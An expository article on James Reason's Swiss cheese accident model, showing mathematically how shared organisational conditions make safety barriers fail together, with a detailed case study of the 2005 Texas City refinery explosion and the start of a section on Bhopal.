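# Latent organisational conditions as shared weaknesses in Swiss cheese barrier models

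## The Swiss cheese model and latent conditions

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in systems with several safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes in the slice. One hole rarely causes harm, because the next slice stops whatever comes through. Harm occurs when holes in all the slices line up. The English psychologist James Reason developed the model between the late 1980s and 2000, and accident investigators in transport, energy and health care have used it ever since. Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, call it the most popular model of accident causation.

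The familiar picture does not show where the holes come from. Reason thought that many of them begin with decisions that managers and designers made long before the accident and far away from it. If he was right, an organisation might weaken several of its safeguards with a single decision, and an extra safeguard would then give less protection than it seems to.

### Terms

*Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry in the patient-safety glossary of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), explains the slices using the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The example is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms, though most of the details below are invented.

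A *hazard* is a possible source of harm, such as a surgeon about to open the left knee when the right one is injured. A *defensive layer*, or barrier, is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, whether a device, a procedure, a check or a person. AHRQ lists three for this hazard: a convention for showing left and right on X-rays, a protocol for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a second protocol for reviewing the record and checking the mark in the operating room. A *hole* is a weakness that lets a hazard pass through a layer, such as marking ink that washes off when a nurse cleans the skin.

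Holes have two origins. An *active failure* is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, and it has an immediate effect. For example, a nurse ticks the box for the last check without looking at the knee. A *latent condition* is a weakness that design, management or resourcing created earlier, and it may go unnoticed until something triggers it. For example, the hospital may have packed its operating list so tightly that nobody has time for the last check, but nothing goes wrong for months.

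*Defence in depth* is the use of several layers so that the failure of one does not cause harm. A wrongly labelled X-ray hurts nobody if the surgeon asks the patient which knee is sore and signs that one. How much the extra layers help depends on their *independence*, which means that the failure of one layer does not change the probability that another fails. If A and B are independent failures of two layers, then P(B given A) = P(B), and so P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). For example, if the X-ray label and the signature are each wrong in one case in 100, and these errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000.

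A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several components or layers fail. For example, a clerk enters the wrong knee in the patient's record, the surgeon copies the entry when signing, and the operating team checks the signature against the same entry. In *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?*, a World Bank working paper, Rasmussen and Batstone (1989) extended the idea from machinery to institutions. They described the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as a "common mode" failure and considered the regulator as much a part of the problem as the individual lenders.

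The clerk's error defeats every check at once. A *shared organisational condition* is a latent condition that affects two or more layers because one organisation runs them, and its effect is usually subtler. The overfull operating list makes each check slightly more likely to fail without disabling any of them.

### From a napkin to a slice of cheese

Reason studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. He had switched to psychology after two years of medical studies, and he began collecting slips in the early 1970s after he spooned cat food into his teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his work from there to the disasters of the 1980s, when inquiries looked beyond the operator at the controls to the organisation. Reason wanted a way to show how the operator's actions and the organisation were connected.

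John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, had met Reason in 1981 at a conference on human error prompted by the Three Mile Island accident. In 1987 Wreathall was staying with Reason, who was struggling with the book that became *Human Error*, and one evening in a pub they sketched the first version of the model on a paper napkin. Reason recalled that Wreathall drew overlapping planes and he added the holes. The planes came from nuclear engineering, where designers set cooling systems, automatic shutdowns and containment one behind another. Applying this scheme to people and departments was new. An earlier history, *From theory to practice*, based partly on 2014 interviews with both men, also presents the model as their joint work.

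Besides the holes, Reason contributed a medical metaphor. In October 1988 he presented "Resident Pathogens and Risk Management" at a World Bank workshop where Wreathall also spoke. He argued that industrial accidents, like cancer and heart disease, arise when several factors combine, each necessary but none sufficient. Some of these factors are in the system long before the accident, just as a pathogen can live in a body for years before stress or a poison triggers illness.

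The model's two sources fit together less well than its success suggests. A row of barriers implies separate objects, each with its own faults, whereas pathogens live in one body, and a body in poor condition may be weak in several organs at once.

The Swiss cheese image was the last part of the model to appear. Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, proposed it in the early 1990s, based on the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings. A 1995 book on aviation made some use of it. It reached a wide public in 2000, when Reason wrote for doctors in the *British Medical Journal* and simplified his drawing for readers who knew little about human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems.

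### What each drawing includes

Reason redrew the model repeatedly in those years, and the versions differ on how a manager's decision reaches the defences, which is the point that matters most for shared weaknesses.

The five planes in the 1990 drawing are decision makers, line management, preconditions, productive activities and defences (Reason, 1990, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*). Decision makers are the designers and senior executives who set goals and allocate money, equipment, people and time. Line management turns those goals into the work of departments such as training and maintenance. Preconditions include reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce. Only the fifth plane consists of defensive layers in the sense defined above; the other four are stages of production. A bad decision leads to a deficient department, then to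 a state such as time pressure or ignorance of the system, then to an unsafe act, which the defences are meant to stop. In the drawing, management thus affects the defences through the mistakes of front-line workers, but Reason also allowed in the text that latent failures could occur in the defences themselves.

A 1993 version of the model has a second route, an arrow along the bottom that runs from managerial decisions straight to the barriers, with no unsafe act in between. Larouzee and Le Coze connect this route to accident reports, including the one on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had convinced Reason that a catastrophe can occur without any active failure. A vertical version followed in 1995, with separate pathways for human error and barrier failure, but Reason soon dropped it and nobody seems to have taken it up.

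By 1997 Reason had reduced the main line of the drawing to hazards, defences and losses. A triangle arranges the factors that can alter the defences, including organisational ones, by their distance in space and time from the accident. He had also stopped trying to separate production from protection, because pilots and train drivers do both. In the same period, he replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions" on the advice of Wreathall, who pointed out that a decision can leave a weakness behind without being an error. A hospital that moves nurses to an overcrowded emergency ward may be choosing well and still leave the operating rooms with too few people to do the checks.

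The best-known drawing of the model dates from 2000. It shows slices, an arrow through the holes, and two labels, "Hazards" and "Losses". It leaves out management and the distinction between active failures and latent conditions, but the article it appears in, *Human error* (Reason, 2000), covers both. Reason describes two kinds of effect that latent conditions have. They produce workplaces that provoke mistakes, through understaffing, fatigue or poor equipment, and they create long-lasting holes in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts or procedures that nobody can follow. The 1993 version of the model showed the second effect as a direct arrow.

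| Version | What the drawing contains | Route from management decisions to the defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Five planes, from decision makers to defences | Indirect, by way of departments, working conditions and unsafe acts |
| 1993 | Latent errors spreading through the organisation | A direct arrow, besides the indirect route |
| 1997 | Hazards, defences and losses, with a triangle of contributing factors | Organisational factors appear among those that can alter the defences |
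| 2000 | Slices of cheese, an arrow, "Hazards" and "Losses" | None; the accompanying text describes one |

This omission has had consequences. In a 2005 study summarised by Larouzee and Le Coze, Thomas Perneger showed the cheese drawing without any text to health professionals who regularly used the model. Most correctly took a slice for a barrier and a hole for a failure, but few understood that a hole can stand for a latent condition as well as for an unsafe act. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because they had described themselves as comfortable with the model. The published criticism also addresses only the 2000 version, as far as Larouzee and Le Coze know, including the engineer Nancy Leveson's charge that the model assumes independent barriers.

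Even careful users of the model do not agree on what a slice is. *Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes accidents as the breakdown or absence of safety barriers across four levels of an organisation, one of which is unsafe acts. On this reading, the higher levels are also slices with their own holes. In the 1993 arrow, management instead makes the holes in the slices. The difference is large, because good management counted as a slice adds one layer of protection, whereas bad management that makes holes can weaken every layer.

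### The higher the rank, the more pathogens

The 1988 paper contained several hypotheses, which Larouzee and Le Coze list:

1. The more resident pathogens a system has, the more likely an accident is.
2. The more complex the system, the more pathogens it can contain.
3. A simple system with poor defences is more vulnerable to pathogens than a complex and well-defended one.
4. The higher a person stands in the hierarchy, the greater his or her potential to generate pathogens.
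5. People can detect pathogens before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict and usually come to light afterwards.

Reason concluded that safety managers should spend their effort on finding pathogens rather than on preventing individual slips. In support, he cited figures in 1990 from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52 per cent to human performance, 33 per cent to design and 7 per cent to manufacturing, so at least 92 per cent were man-made. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. That figure appears to equal the share for failure to follow procedures (16 per cent of the 52 per cent), which would mean that he attributed all the other human performance problems, including deficient training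 and miscommunication, to maintenance or management. Counting some of those problems as operator errors would give operators a larger share. Investigators also find latent conditions more readily the further back they look, and Reason himself wrote in 1997 that attention might have shifted too far towards remote causes.

The fourth hypothesis is the most relevant to shared weaknesses. Reason wrote in 1990 that rank increases a person's *opportunity* for generating pathogens. He did not claim that executives are more careless than nurses or fitters. A fitter who leaves a bolt loose affects one machine, and the next inspection may catch it. An executive who shortens a budget or a schedule affects every department that depends on it, and the damage looks different in each. Operations departments end up with too few people or unworkable rosters, trainers pass on inadequate skills, maintenance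 is badly planned, and purchasers buy defective equipment. Each of these problems then causes others. Poor training alone can lead to excessive workload, misjudged hazards and low motivation. The psychologist Patrick Hudson suggested to Reason the terms *type* for the general failure and *tokens* for the particular problems it produces. People who treat the tokens one at a time may never notice that they belong to the same type.

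Reason also argued that executives' mistakes would tend to favour production over safety when the two compete for money or time. Spending on production has fairly certain results and brings good news quickly, while spending on safety has uncertain results and the feedback is mostly negative, intermittent and often misleading until there is a serious accident. If a bad safety record does reach executives, they can blame careless operators and treat the long list of safety devices already in place as a reason not to ask what condition the devices are in.

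An executive who can weaken several departments at once can also repair them at once, and Reason expected that correcting one type of failure could remove a whole class of tokens.

None of this tests the model. In 1990, Reason called the metaphor far from a workable theory and its terms still too vague. He said it would fail if investigators could recognise latent failures only after the event. In a 2006 note for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, Reason, Hollnagel and Paries conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, and added that nobody had intended it as a scientific model of that kind (quoted in Larouzee and Le Coze).

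The hypotheses also have a gap, because the first relates accident risk to the total number of pathogens regardless of which defences they affect. Ten weaknesses in the X-ray department leave the other two checks on the knee intact, but the same ten spread over all three checks may let an error through. The fourth hypothesis suggests that decisions at the top spread weaknesses this way. If the hospital's directors cut staff by a tenth, for example, the radiographer might label the image in a hurry, the surgeon might sign the knee after a shorter conversation, and the operating team might skim the final check. The hospital would still have three layers on paper, but they may not be separate if one decision can weaken them all.

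## How a shared condition changes the probability that every layer fails

A staff cut that makes each check of which knee to operate on slightly less reliable can make surgery on the wrong knee far more likely. A model with one hidden variable is enough to show the size of this effect.

### A hospital with two states

Suppose the hospital adds a fourth check, in which a nurse compares the consent form with the record on the morning of the operation. A check fails if it misses a wrong-side error.

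The *organisational state* is how well the hospital is run at a given time, and the model treats it as either good or poor. It is poor with probability q, perhaps because too few people are on duty. Each check fails with probability g in the good state and with a higher probability b in the poor one. Within either state the checks fail independently, so their failures are linked only through the state.

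In the good state all n checks fail with probability gⁿ, and in the poor state with probability bⁿ. Weighting each by how often the state occurs gives

P(all n fail) = (1 − q)gⁿ + qbⁿ

An analyst who does not know about the two states sees only the average failure rate of a check, p = (1 − q)g + qb. If the analyst multiplies the averages for all n checks, the estimated probability that every check fails is pⁿ.

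With q = 0.1, g = 0.05 and b = 0.55, each check fails 10 per cent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10. The analyst multiplies the four averages and gets 0.0001, or one missed error in 10,000. The model gives 0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴, which is about 0.0092, or one in 110, so the analyst's estimate is too low by a factor of about 92. These values were chosen for easy arithmetic, and estimating them for a real organisation is a separate and harder problem.

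The good state contributes about 0.000006 of the 0.0092, so more than 99.9 per cent of the errors that pass all four checks happen in the tenth of the time when the hospital is in a poor state.

| Number of layers | Product of the average failure rates | Probability that all fail | Probability that the last one fails if all the others have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0325 | 0.33 |
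| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0168 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0050 | 0.55 |

The last column shows how the safety margin disappears. The chance that the hospital is in the poor state is 0.1 before any check's result is known. It rises to 0.55 if one check has failed, because failures are much more common in the poor state. If two have failed, it is 0.93, and the third check then fails with probability about 0.52. The first two failures do not affect the third check, but they are evidence that the hospital is in the poor state.

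The correlation between the failures of any two checks is 0.25, which is the probability that both fail minus the product of their separate probabilities (0.0325 − 0.01), divided by p(1 − p) = 0.09. The shared condition multiplies the risk that every layer fails by about 3 with two layers and by 92 with four, even though many people would call a correlation of 0.25 weak.

### Why multiplication errs on the low side

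The direction of the error does not depend on the example's extreme values. Let θ be the failure rate of a layer at a given time, so that θ is 0.05 in the good state and 0.55 in the poor one. The true probability that all n layers fail is the average of θⁿ, whereas the analyst's estimate is the average of θ, raised to the power n. By Jensen's inequality, if the graph of a function curves upwards, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. The graph of θⁿ curves upwards for two or more layers, so the true probability is at least as large as the estimate.

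The proof is short. A curve that bends upwards never falls below its tangent, so if we draw the tangent at the average rate p,

θⁿ ≥ pⁿ + npⁿ⁻¹(θ − p)

Averaging both sides over the states removes the last term, because θ − p averages to zero, so the average of θⁿ is at least pⁿ. The two are equal only if θ never varies, either because the state never changes or because it has no effect on θ.

The layers need not be identical. If the first layer fails with probability g₁ or b₁ and the second with g₂ or b₂, then

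P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + q(1 − q)(b₁ − g₁)(b₂ − g₂)

The second term is the *covariance* of the two failure rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. It is positive whenever both layers are more likely to fail in the poor state, however different they are in other respects. If there are more than two layers and the poor state makes each of them more likely to fail, the product of their average failure rates is still lower than the probability that they all fail.

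Reliability engineers knew this result long before anyone applied it to management. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a model that R. P. Hughes published in 1987 for identical pieces of hardware operating in varying conditions. In this model, the probability that two of them fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across conditions. If one has failed, the probability that the other fails is the average plus the ratio of the variance to the average. In the hospital, the average is 0.1 and the variance is 0.0225, so this probability is 0.1 + 0.0225/0.1 = 0.325.

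Littlewood illustrates the reasoning with two emergency cooling pumps, either of which would be sufficient alone. If the first pump does not start, the conditions are probably hard on all pumps of that type, so one should expect the second to be less reliable too. Hughes used "environment" broadly, and Littlewood gives maintenance policy as an example of one. An organisational state therefore also counts as an environment, although the hospital's checks differ from one another far more than two pumps do.

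Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already derived the same mathematics for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some designers of flight control systems hoped to mask programming errors by giving one specification to several teams and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. They expected that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee defined the difficulty of an input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally difficult, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

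Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect of changing conditions with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under the other with probability 0.6, and each condition holds half the time. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other. Eckhardt and Lee also pointed out that a low failure rate does not make failures independent, because the dependence comes from how much the rate varies. The failures of four excellent safeguards in one organisation may therefore be as strongly linked as those of four mediocre ones.

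Their idea of difficulty also exposes a weakness in the hospital model, which assumes that the checks fail independently within each state. A confused or sedated patient cannot tell the surgeon which knee hurts or correct the nurse with the consent form, so these checks tend to fail together even in a well-run hospital. If difficult cases weaken the checks together within each state, the true risk is higher than 0.0092.

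### How much another layer helps

If the checks failed independently, a fifth check that misses one error in ten would cut the risk by a factor of 10. In the model it cuts the risk from 0.0092 to 0.0050, a factor of about 1.8, because the fifth check matters almost only when the other four have failed. When they have, the hospital is nearly always in its poor state, where the new check, like the others, misses 55 per cent of errors. Each further check of this kind also cuts the risk by a factor of about 1.8, so the hospital would need twelve checks in total to reach the 0.0001 that the analyst believed four provided.

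Eckhardt and Lee calculated a similar gap for software. They assumed that most inputs cause no trouble and a few cause errors by up to a tenth of all programmers, with an average failure rate of 0.0002. Five programs that voted on each output failed about a hundred times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than a hundred thousand times. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real programs and chose the distribution because it seemed reasonable, so the figures show the possible effect of dependence, not its actual strength.

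Changing what the layers have in common helps much more. Suppose the hospital replaces one of its four checks with an equally good one that its own state cannot affect. The new check misses one error in ten whatever state the hospital is in. The probability that all four fail falls to 0.01675 × 0.1, or about 0.0017, which is less than a fifth of its previous value. Replacing two checks gives 0.0325 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, and replacing three gives exactly 0.0001. One check can therefore stay exposed to the hospital's state without raising this probability, because no other exposed check can fail with it.

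A hospital that cannot replace its checks can still reduce how often the poor state occurs or how often the checks fail. Making the poor state half as common halves the risk. Halving b, so that a check misses 27.5 per cent of errors in bad times instead of 55, cuts the risk to about a sixteenth, because the improvement applies to all four checks. Halving g, the failure rate in good times, leaves the risk at about 0.0092, although the average failure rate of each check falls from 10 per cent to 7.75. The analyst would conclude from that lower average that the risk had fallen to about a third of its previous value.

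Adding layers can increase the probability of failure when the layers vote. In the hospital, one successful check is enough to stop the operation, but some safeguards act only when a majority agrees, as a panel of reviewers might. If the reviewers had the same failure rates as the checks, a panel of three would reach the wrong decision with probability 0.064, a panel of five with 0.060 and a panel of seven with 0.061. As the panel grows further, the probability rises back towards 0.1, the failure rate of a single reviewer. This happens because each reviewer in the poor state is wrong more often than right, so a larger panel is more likely to decide wrongly. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern for programs that vote on inputs difficult enough to make more than half of them fail.

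### The beta-factor model

Engineers who calculate the reliability of safety equipment usually handle shared failures with a single number. K. N. Fleming introduced the *beta-factor model* in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, call it perhaps the most widely used approach across industries. The model splits a component's failures into those that happen to it alone and those that come from a common cause. β is the share that comes from the common cause. If a layer fails with probability p, then approximately

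P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

The second term does not shrink as n grows, because the model assumes that a common-cause failure makes every component fail at once. This makes it a special case of the organisational-state model, in which the poor state has probability q = βp and every layer fails in that state (b = 1).

The beta-factor model overestimates the probability that all four of the hospital's checks fail. Fitting it to two of the checks, which fail together with probability 0.0325, gives a β of about 0.27. With that β, the probability that all four fail is about 0.027, three times the hospital's figure of 0.0092, and adding more checks would not bring it below that. The model tends to undervalue additional layers because a run-down organisation usually weakens its safeguards without disabling them all. Even so, its proportional error is much smaller than that of the analyst's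 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about 90.

Engineers seldom have the data to measure β, and often estimate it with a checklist. In a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, engineers grade a system on eight factors and add up the scores. A system with the worst grade on every factor scores 15,100 points, of which procedures and training account for 4,500, and gets a β of 0.30. The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, has 37 questions. Ten of them concern human matters, including two on competence, training and safety culture, and the resulting β lies between 0.005 and 0.10, depending on the type of device. Both checklists evidently include the quality of an organisation as a cause of joint failure. How much weight it deserves is a matter of judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen note the criticism that the standard's scores seem arbitrary and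 are unexplained.

Dependence of the size engineers have reported greatly changes how reliable each component must be. Littlewood cites a British study from 1981 that had some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4. Its example was a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands. With realistic common causes, the limit drops to only about five.

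Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant when components improve. Better testing and maintenance may remove faults that affect one component at a time but leave the shared ones, which would raise β. In the hospital, for example, halving g makes each check more reliable but raises the chance that a second check fails after the first has failed from 0.33 to 0.40.

### What tests can reveal

Suppose the hospital audits its checks one at a time over several years, sending each a few hundred records with planted errors, and finds that each check misses 10 per cent of them. This result fits three different hospitals. In the hospital in the example, all four checks fail together with probability 0.0092. In a second hospital, each check has a 10 per cent chance of missing an error, whatever the state, and the probability is 0.0001. In a third, all the checks catch every error nine-tenths of the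 time and miss every error for the other tenth, and the probability is 0.1. Each check has the same average failure rate in all three hospitals, so measuring that rate more precisely would not tell them apart.

The timing of the audits can make the estimate even less accurate. If the hospital tests its checks only when it has staff to spare, it will probably find a failure rate of 5 per cent for each check. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of about 0.000006 that every check fails, which is too low by a factor of nearly 1,500.

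An auditor who kept a monthly record for one check would see its failure rate swing between 5 and 55 per cent, but could not tell whether a bad month for the X-ray department was also a bad month for the operating team. To find a shared state, the auditor needs to know how the checks did on the same cases, or at least in the same periods. Normal work rarely produces such data, because once the surgeon has caught a wrong label, nobody learns whether the operating team would have caught it too. To collect the data, the hospital would have to plant errors and let them continue through all four checks even after one check had found them.

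With such records, an auditor could count how often a given check fails, and how often two or three given checks fail together. The model has three unknowns, q, g and b, and in the example these three frequencies (0.1, 0.0325 and 0.01675) are enough to determine them, but the first two are not. If identical checks each fail 10 per cent of the time and any two fail together 3.25 per cent of the time, the probability that four fail together can lie anywhere from about 0.0034 to 0.027, depending on how the failure rate varies. Even the lower figure is 34 times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the four failure rates.

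The number of cases also matters less than the number of different periods they come from. A thousand errors planted in one good week would show each check failing 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, because the checks are independent within a state. If each month's state were a separate draw, twelve months of audits would still have a 28 per cent chance of missing the poor state altogether.

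The American nuclear industry has collected data on joint failures for decades. Its *probabilistic risk assessments*, which calculate the frequency of accidents from the failure probabilities of a plant's parts, mostly use refinements of the beta factor. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the refinement that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses. For a group of four pumps, analysts count the events in which exactly one, two, three or four of them failed, and divide each count by the total number of events. This drops the beta factor's assumption that a common cause always disables the whole group.

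A newer version of the method does the same for each of five types of cause, one of which covers human error, poor maintenance and inadequate procedures. For one class of motor-driven pump failures, two pumps fail together in 1.9 per cent of failures with a human cause, compared with 1.1 per cent of all failures. Across all kinds of equipment, however, the starting estimate for human causes is slightly lower than the general one.

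The more serious limitation for studying shared organisational conditions is what analysts count as a common-cause group. An NRC report on its plant models describes such a group as usually consisting of components that are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and surroundings. Two similar pumps belong to the same group, but a pump is not normally grouped with the training of the operators who should notice that it has stopped, even though one manager may have cut the budget for both.

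The data are also becoming scarcer. Ma and colleagues report 164 common-cause events in American plants from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and they expect the estimates to become harder to make. Some of that decline may reflect improvements in the plants, but it leaves the safest organisations with the least evidence for checking an assumption of independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) came to a similar view of software in *Modeling software design diversity*. They concluded that the assumption of independence is untenable, so someone has to assess the actual dependence in a given system, which is hard.

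### Layers that do better than independence

All of the results so far depend on the layers getting worse together. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed that simultaneous failure is less likely if designers force the versions of a program to differ, for instance by having the teams use different methods. In theory, the versions could fail together less often than independent versions, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. They treated a method as a sequence of decisions and showed that versions built on different decisions are likely to behave differently. Safeguards under the same management share many of the decisions behind them, even when they look different.

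A shared state can make two layers less likely to fail together if it makes one worse and the other better, because the covariance in the formula for two layers is then negative. For example, the hospital might move a nurse from the morning check to the final check in the operating room for a tenth of the time. The morning check then misses 55 per cent of errors, against 5 per cent otherwise, and the final check misses 1 per cent, against 11 per cent otherwise. Each check still misses 10 per cent of errors on average. The probability that both miss an error is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055, little more than half of the 0.01 that independence would give.

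Littlewood applied the argument to hardware, using an invented record of 20 demands on a system with two components of type A and two of type B. He estimated that a pair of A components would fail together with probability 0.091, a pair of B components with probability 0.076 and a mixed pair with probability 0.066. The mixed pair was the least likely to fail, but its probability would have been 0.029 if the failures were independent, so the two types still tended to fail under the same conditions. He sorted the demands into environments by their outcomes, a step he called unrealistic, so the example only shows how the method works. He thought that pairs that fail together less often than independence predicts might be very rare in practice. He also showed that a mixed pair is better on average than a matched pair when there is no reason to prefer either type. Someone who knows which type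 is more reliable may do better by using two components of that type.

Organisations probably produce negative covariance less often than the nurse example suggests, because it requires a decision that strengthens one layer by weakening another. If the hospital dismisses the nurse, the morning check gets worse and the final check does not change. The covariance is then zero, and multiplying the two average failure probabilities gives the correct probability that both checks fail. If the hospital cuts the staff of both checks, the covariance is positive and the product is too low.

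## Budget cuts that weaken several layers at once

In the hospital example, a staff cut weakens every check by assumption. In a real plant, several people in turn decide where to save before a budget cut weakens any safeguard.

Two of the best-known examples are the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, for which there is a detailed financial record, and the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The Bhopal leak killed far more people, but the role of money there is harder to establish.

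### Texas City: the budget

Most of what follows comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). The Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted 370 interviews.

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. That year the head of BP's refining and marketing business told the refining executives to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent, and made clear that this was closer to an order than a target. The refinery's fixed costs fell by 23.2 per cent from 1998 to 1999, after inflation, and its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 per cent. The savings came from maintenance, inspection and supervisory staff, fire drills, training courses and turnarounds, the planned shutdowns for repairing units. Managers also expected to employ about 15 per cent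 fewer people.

Budget pressure returned in October 2002, when BP's vice-president for refining wrote that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The manager of the part of Texas City where the explosion later happened told supervisors not to compromise safety, but also ordered cuts, including a halt to new training courses. In the same period the refinery's managers decided to keep using blowdown drums, old vessels that collected emergency releases and vented them to the open air. Decisions affecting two unrelated safeguards, training and emergency venting, thus came soon after one financial warning. In 2004 the refinery set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 per cent, and late that year BP's refining executives issued a 25 per cent budget "challenge" for 2005, as EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reported.

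### Texas City: the layers

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light from heavy hydrocarbons. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, although several layers of protection should have stopped them.

The tower's level transmitter covered only the bottom nine feet. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet and a falling level, while the liquid stood at 158 feet. A separate alarm, set at about the same height, never sounded, and the operator at the control board took its silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. Workers could not check the level through the sight glass, which had been too dirty to use for several years. The computer display showed flow into and out of the unit on different screens.

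The board operator was running three process units alone. BP had assessed that those units took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, and a startup added to that work. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and slept five or six hours a night. The only supervisor on shift with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. The operator's training had not covered the danger of overfilling a tower.

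At 1:14 p.m. the liquid spilled over the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves. In six minutes they sent about 51,900 gallons towards a blowdown drum and stack that together held 22,800. Some of the liquid ran into the sewer and some erupted from the stack, evaporated and ignited. The explosion injured 180 people and killed 15, all contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

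### Which links the investigators documented

The evidence is strongest for training. The Texas City refinery's 1999 cost-reduction plan included reducing off-shift training for board operators, closing the refinery's central training organisation and, for the "short term", ending all training that the federal safety regulator did not require. Between 1998 and 2004, the training budget for BP's sites in the area fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million, and the training staff fell from 28 people to eight. The head of the department told investigators that BP had replaced classroom teaching with computer courses to save money. He also blamed a lack of funds for the absence of simulators, on which operators could have practised a difficult startup.

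The training coordinator for the unit that exploded spent only about 5 per cent of his time training people. For much of the rest he stood in for the superintendent or a supervisor, or worked on maintenance shutdowns. A staff shortage can so weaken training even when the training budget stays the same.

The staffing link is partly documented. In 1999 BP merged two board operators' jobs into one, and reviews that year and in 2001 recommended a second operator for startups. Managers provided one for some kinds of startup but not for this tower's. The Board's conclusion that a second operator would have noticed the imbalance is a judgement, though a reasonable one.

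Linking fatigue to the budget cuts takes more inference. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker panel, found that Texas City's operators and maintenance workers averaged 27 per cent overtime over four years, which it saw as a symptom of understaffing. But the 29 days without a break also followed from BP's usual schedule for turnarounds and its lack of a rule on rest, and a better-staffed refinery with the same schedule might have had tired operators too. The Board said only that fatigue had probably contributed.

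The link between the state of the instruments and cost cutting is circumstantial. Supervisors knew that the level transmitter needed repair but put the work off until after the startup because there was too little time. The day before the explosion, a supervisor stopped technicians from checking the alarms for the same reason, then initialled the form as if they had finished. Two other documents link time pressure to cost. In a 2003 assessment, staff from the same part of the refinery complained that cost cutting had interfered with their work on turnarounds and that reliability improvements were usually what was cut. After a fire in another unit in March 2004, BP's investigators described an "intimidation to meet schedule and budget".

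The blowdown drum has a documented link to cost, but its history goes back to the 1950s. In 1997 Amoco replaced it with similar equipment, although company standards called for something safer, such as a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. BP's engineers proposed connecting the replacement to a flare in 2002, but BP chose a cheaper option.

BP has disputed that budget cuts harmed safety at Texas City. A spokesman pointed out that the company's own accident report had not named funding decisions as root causes, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the instruments but much weaker for training, where the evidence comes from BP's own cost-reduction plan and head of training.

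A 2004 strategy paper by Texas City's managers shows how cuts to different layers can make each other worse. The managers wrote that they would rely on people and procedures rather than new hardware wherever possible, and acknowledged a "shrinking margin for error". They were relying more on operators after years of reducing the operators' numbers and training.

BP had a procedure for reviewing the safety of changes, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the refinery did not apply it effectively to changes in people, policies or organisation. The Board asked the federal regulator to make companies evaluate the safety effects of mergers, downsizing and budget cuts. Such a review would have to consider the cuts together. Someone who examined the loss of a classroom course, a board operator's job and a repair slot one at a time might reasonably have accepted each, even though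 the startup in March 2005 needed the course, the operator and the repair.

### Bhopal: what had stopped working

The Bhopal plant made pesticide from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that reacts with water and gives off heat. On the night of 2 December 1984, between 450 and 900 kilograms of water entered a tank holding 41 tonnes of MIC. The tank overheated and about 40 tonnes of toxic vapour escaped over the city. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official death toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the immediate deaths at close to 3,800.

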